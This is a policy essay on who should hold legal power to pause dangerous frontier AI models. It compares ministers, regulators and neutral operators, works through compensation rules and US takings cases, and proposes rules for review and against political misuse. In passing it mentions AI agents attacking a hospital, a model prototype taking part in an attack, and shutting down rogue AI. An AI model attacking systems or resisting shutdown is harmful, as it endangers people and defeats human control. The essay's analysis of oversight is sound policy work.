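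Payment and review affect how much power it is safe to give anyone. A minister whose orders go before a court within a week can reasonably hold broader power than one whose orders can stand for a year while a lawsuit proceeds.

### Four possible holders

| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness | Closest grid example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister or department | Acts within hours and sees secret intelligence | May favour or punish particular companies | US Secretary of Energy |
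| Independent regulator | Technical staff and published procedures | Usually slow | FERC |
| Neutral operator | Constant practice and no stake in who gains | Doesn't yet exist for AI | NESO, MISO |
| Industry body under public oversight | Knows the technology best | Members judge themselves and their rivals | NERC |

Voters can remove a government that misuses an emergency power, which is a good argument for giving such powers to a minister. But ministers have other aims too, and the Campbell orders show that they can override the technical bodies. The FRONTIER Act would carry the same risk. Under the US House of Representatives text, the Secretary of Commerce must consult a specialist Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Secretary appoints that official and can ignore the advice.

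An independent regulator would be harder to turn against a company, because its members normally serve fixed terms and must follow published procedures. That protection has weakened in the United States, where President Trump has dismissed members of several independent agencies since 2025. Regulators also tend to take months to act. FERC approves reliability standards and penalties but leaves minute-by-minute emergencies to grid operators.

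A judge, as in Anthropic's draft, would be more independent still, but would have to wait for others to bring evidence of danger. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the models and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. AI companies could pay them, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

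AI safety advocates complained that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Three days is too long if agents are already attacking a hospital. Judges are better suited to reviewing an order soon after someone else issues it.

### Why grid operators can be neutral

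Grid operators can give orders to competing companies because they have little to gain from favouring one of them. When FERC opened the American grid to competition in 1996, it set the principle that independent system operators and their employees should have no financial interest in any company in the power market. Britain went further in 2024, when the government bought the system operator, NESO, from National Grid, which owns transmission lines. Operators cover their costs through regulated fees that don't depend on whose plant runs.

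Bias by grid operators is also easier to detect, because they give many instructions under published rules and a market monitor can look for a pattern that favours one owner. Anyone can check the grid's frequency, and every plant owner loses if the grid collapses.

A neutral AI operator would need similar conditions:

- neither it nor its staff could own models, data centres or shares in AI companies;
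- all large developers would fund it through a fixed formula, whatever orders it gave;
- it would have direct access to usage and incident records at every covered company;
- it would publish its criteria in advance, and an outside auditor would check how it applied them.

Even then, neutrality would be harder to achieve than on the grid. There are only a few leading developers, so pausing one model would send its customers to identifiable rivals. Most people qualified to judge the strongest models have worked for these companies or hope to. An AI operator would also have no daily balancing to do, and without practice it might fail to act in its first emergency or badly overreact. So it would need routine work, such as running drills, checking fallback plans and tracing attacks by unknown agents.

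### An AI version of NERC

Christopher Covino, a cyber policy adviser writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that NERC is a good model for AI. Congress gave NERC its legal role after the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. Covino thinks a new government regulator for AI probably couldn't get through Congress, but an arrangement like NERC's could, because Republicans had sponsored a comparable plan for water utilities and the industry had supported it. The leading AI developers also have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, that could become a standards body.

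Covino accepts that companies might write lax standards or capture the body that polices them. As a remedy, Covino proposes having a technically competent government agency supervise the body and giving civil society a formal role. Covino also notes that the grid's self-regulation took decades to develop, and that AI policy doesn't have that long.

Macey and colleagues explain why the arrangement once worked for electricity. Utilities were regulated monopolies, so they could recover the cost of reliability from customers and earn a return on it. They also had reason to watch their neighbours, because one utility's failure could black out a whole region. Regulators knew whom to blame when something went wrong. These conditions began to break down in the 1990s as competition spread. NERC still has great expertise in conventional power plants, but Macey and colleagues argue that it now favours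 established companies and needs more direct government oversight.

AI companies have the expertise but lack most of the other conditions. They compete fiercely and can't pass safety costs on to captive customers. One developer's failure doesn't shut down a competitor's service, and may even bring the competitor new customers. A serious accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, which gives the companies some reason to police each other, but a weaker one than the fear of a shared blackout.

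Like NERC, an AI body could write standards for things such as drills, record-keeping and safe ways to stop agents, but someone else would have to give the emergency orders.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes several competing private bodies instead of one. The government would authorise them, and developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Competition might produce better tests than a single regulator would. The scheme wouldn't work for emergency orders, because a developer could pick the most lenient body or stay out.

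Proposals in Congress have moved beyond private auditing. The House draft of June 2026 relied on private-sector audits and gave no federal agency a veto, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A month later, the FRONTIER Act combined licensed private verifiers with the Secretary's emergency power. In September, Senate negotiators also wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

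The best arrangement would probably require more approval for longer orders. A neutral operator could issue the three-day orders, a minister would have to approve an extension to 15 days, and anything longer would need a court's approval as well. The operator would gain practice with short orders, and no single official could keep a model off for months.

An order could fail even if the law named the right official to issue it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. They conclude that if companies don't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. A law should therefore let the operator ask a judge to enforce an order the same day. It should also include the duty Perez proposes, to maintain a working way to stop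 an AI agent at every place where somebody could halt it.

### Separate powers over training and deployment

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to control how fast companies develop AI as well as what they release. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and "pacing the frontier". He still opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

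Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post citing Reuters, says Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days, though it has also delayed part of its next model's training by at least six weeks. The proposals were received coolly outside the company, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Rivals might reasonably suspect a leading developer of favouring rules that it can easily bear.

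A waiting period takes nothing away from existing users, so a regulator with ordinary procedures could run it. If the emergency power to pause deployed models also covered waiting periods, officials could use a brief scare to impose long-lasting limits on research.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model. The order would also cover any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, unless the Secretary specified otherwise. This would stop a company from selling a close copy under a new name, but it could also hold up years of research.

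A strict separation, however, would leave out models like the OpenAI prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack but had no customers. An emergency power should therefore cover any running model that can affect outside systems, whether or not the company sells it. A separate law, with its own evidence and procedures, could then limit the training of new models.

### Three ways to pay an AI company

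Grid operators usually pay the owners of plants they turn down, but neither the emergency section of the FRONTIER Act nor Lieu's bill provides for compensation. Congress could continue to offer none, reimburse proven costs or cover lost profits.

Suppose a developer earns $20 million a day from its main model, and the government pauses the model for ten days. Most users accept an older model, so the developer still earns $12 million a day. It loses $80 million of revenue but saves $20 million in running costs, which leaves it $60 million worse off. It spends another $10 million on moving customers and building a better filter. Businesses that relied on the main model lose $40 million between them.

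| Rule | Government pays the developer | Developer bears | Customers bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | $0 | $70 million | $40 million |
| Proven costs | $10 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| Lost profit and costs | $70 million | $0 | $40 million |

Requiring the government to compensate developers can discourage careless orders. Suppose the full pause costs the developer $70 million, but officials could have dealt with the danger by blocking one capability, at a cost of $5 million. Choosing the block would save the government $65 million if it had to compensate the developer in full, but nothing if it paid no compensation. This saving will influence officials only if the money comes from their own budget. In the United States, court awards against the government usually come from a general Treasury fund, so the department that issued a bad order might bear little of the cost.

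The argument against payment is strongest when the developer caused the danger. A company that skipped its tests and quickly signed up millions of customers would receive more than a careful company with fewer users. Payment would also give the developer less reason to fix a fault before the government stepped in. Even the $10 million for proven costs is debatable, because the developer perhaps should have built the better filter before release.

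A tribunal could decide the payment after the emergency, when it knew more. It could award the full $70 million if the order was unlawful, and the $10 million of proven costs if the order was lawful but the developer had done nothing wrong. A developer that had hidden test results or ignored a known fault would get nothing. Officials could then act on honest suspicion without risking a huge bill, but would still have a reason to stay within the law. Tribunals would still struggle to define fault, because even a careful developer's model can be jailbroken. A fair test would be whether the developer had followed published safety standards and promptly reported what it knew.

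### What the US Constitution requires

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts decide when an order to stop using property amounts to taking it, and in emergencies they have often sided with the government.

In October 1942, during the Second World War, the US War Production Board ordered gold mines it considered non-essential to close, hoping that their workers would move to mines producing copper and other essential metals. The order lasted until 1945. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing. The Court reasoned that the government had not occupied the mines or used their equipment, and that war justified controls that would otherwise be intolerable. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that the owners were in practice no better off than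 if the government had taken temporary possession.

The Court had reached the opposite result in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), where the government had taken over a coal mine to avert a strike. An order to pause an AI model looks more like the closure of the gold mines. If officials used the company's idle chips for their own work, the company would have a much stronger claim to compensation.

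In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for oil terminals in Manila that the US Army demolished in December 1941 to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The government had already paid for the fuel and equipment it used or destroyed. The Court compared the demolition to destroying a building to stop a fire from spreading through a town. The two dissenting justices thought the public should pay for property destroyed to help win a war. The terminals' owners were blameless, so the case suggests that an AI company might get no compensation even if it was not at fault for its model being dangerous. But the threat to Manila was immediate and obvious, which may not be true of a suspected flaw in a model.

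In peacetime, courts would probably start from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station. The Supreme Court found no taking, since the owner could keep using the station as before. It weighed the economic effect on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

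The developer in the invented example would have a weak case on the first test, because its $70 million loss is less than 1 per cent of the $7.3 billion in sales the model normally brings in each year. On the second, it could argue that no emergency law existed when it invested, but anyone who invested after Congress passed one could not. On the third, a general safety measure would be easier to defend than an order that singled out one company without good reason.

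A small developer that lost its only model for a year would have a better claim to compensation, though not a certain one. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The Constitution would therefore seldom require payment for a short pause. Congress could still provide for payment, as it already does in section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act.

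### Customers who did nothing wrong

The customers had the least control over the danger, yet they bear the same $40 million loss under all three payment rules. Legion, the legal technology company that sued over the June withdrawal, called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform.

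Legion asked the court to cancel the order. A customer that sought compensation instead would face an unhelpful precedent, *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of steel plate for 1918, and a customer lost a contract to buy some of it cheaply. The Supreme Court ruled that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, so the customer got nothing.

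A fund paid for by large AI developers would be better than leaving customers to sue. If the covered companies together earned $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $100 million. The fund could repay the documented cost of switching to another model and perhaps make emergency loans to small businesses. It shouldn't replace all lost sales, because customers would then have little reason to arrange a backup. If switching accounted for $15 million of the $40 million in the example, the fund could cover it and have $85 million of that year's levy left.

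### Rules for reviewing an order

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed review rules of the American bills. The table compares them with a stricter set of proposed rules based on the grid cases and the June withdrawal.

| Safeguard | Proposed rule | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Written grounds | The company gets the reasons with the order, and the public within three days | The company and Congress get preliminary reasons; the public gets a redacted version only of final orders |
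| Expiry | 3 days, then 15 | Up to 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 for a final one |
| Renewal | Better-tested evidence each time | A new finding each time, with no limit on renewals |
| Court review | A ruling within seven days | No review of a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until there is a final order |
| Protection for companies that obey | Covers reasonable steps to comply | None in the emergency section |
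| Inquiry | Public report within 90 days by an outside body | The Secretary reports to Congress every six months |

The Act would require a written order to describe the risk in reasonable detail, set the conditions for lifting the order and, where possible, explain how the company could correct the problem. These requirements would have solved much of the trouble in June, when Anthropic's engineers had to guess some of this information. The Secretary could remove sensitive details from the published version, but would have to justify doing so.

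The Act's expiry dates are less reassuring. The Secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order unless the facts were materially different, which is a good rule. But a final order could run for 90 days and be renewed any number of times, much like the Campbell orders.

For each renewal, officials should have to show that the evidence has become more reliable. They should not have to show that it has become more alarming, because the danger can persist without any new findings, such as when water companies need another month to install a repair.

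The Act's worst weakness is the delay before court review. A company could ask for a hearing up to ten days after receiving the order, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If the company sued over the final order, the court would have another ten days to set a schedule. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under this timetable they could have ended before any court examined the evidence.

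American courts can move faster. Judges regularly decide within days whether to grant a temporary restraining order, which blocks an action until they can hear the case fully. A judge reviewing an AI order could check whether the sign of danger cited in the order was real, whether officials had considered milder measures and whether they had treated similar models alike. These checks wouldn't require the judge to forecast the model's behaviour. Technical experts with security clearance could explain the secret evidence. The order should normally stay in force during that week, but the judge should be able to suspend it at once if it had no apparent basis.

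Companies need legal protection because complying quickly may force them to break contracts. Grid law protects plant owners from environmental claims, but protection for AI companies would have to cover customers' claims too. If it covered only what an order literally required, it might not have protected Anthropic when the company cut off American users in June. It should cover any reasonable step needed to comply, but not the carelessness that created the danger.

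An inquiry after each order should also examine whether officials acted too late. Perez describes how, in February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, walked past a man trapped in an escalator. Nobody pressed the stop button for more than twenty minutes, and the man later died. Officials who fear criticism for stopping a popular AI service may also hesitate. Inquiries should also follow serious incidents in which nobody issued an order, and the body that held the power shouldn't run these inquiries.

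### Political misuse

A government could use a stopping power to punish a company that had annoyed it, or to suppress a model whose answers it disliked. A recent dispute makes the first risk plausible. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, as the *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* recounts. The government then labelled the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge blocked that designation in March, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Regulation News*.

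Less than three months later, the Commerce Department issued the order that took Anthropic's two newest models offline. No published evidence shows that the earlier dispute influenced the order, and officials had a security report from Amazon to act on. But Commerce hadn't published its reasons, so it couldn't easily dispel the suspicion that the dispute had played a part. Written reasons protect honest officials from such suspicion, and they protect companies too. When Commerce lifted the controls, it said it "reserves the right to reevaluate" (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Such an open-ended warning can make a company cautious about criticising the government.

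In June, Amodei said any power to block a model should be limited to four kinds of risk and include safeguards against political favouritism, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. The risks were biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and automated AI research. A closed list also protects speech, because the government couldn't use the power to block a model for criticising the president or giving an unpopular account of history.

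Making each order cover every model with the same dangerous ability would also guard against favouritism, because officials who restricted only one company's model would have to explain why. They could restrict the first model for three days while they tested the others.

The Center for American Progress recommends mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. An override would be hard to use, since Congress would normally have to pass a law that the president could veto. A better rule would end every order after a fixed total period, perhaps 60 days, unless Congress voted to extend it.

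The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause is another useful safeguard. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a leading model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's procedure, and a company could ask a court to block any attempt to bypass it. But officials could try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as protecting trade secrets or foreign policy, so judges would need to look at an order's real purpose as well as its stated one.

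The clause might also not cover a telephone call asking a company to withdraw a model "voluntarily". A company that depends on government contracts and export licences may find it hard to refuse. Officials should have to put every such request in writing and report it to Congress within a few days, whether or not the company complies.
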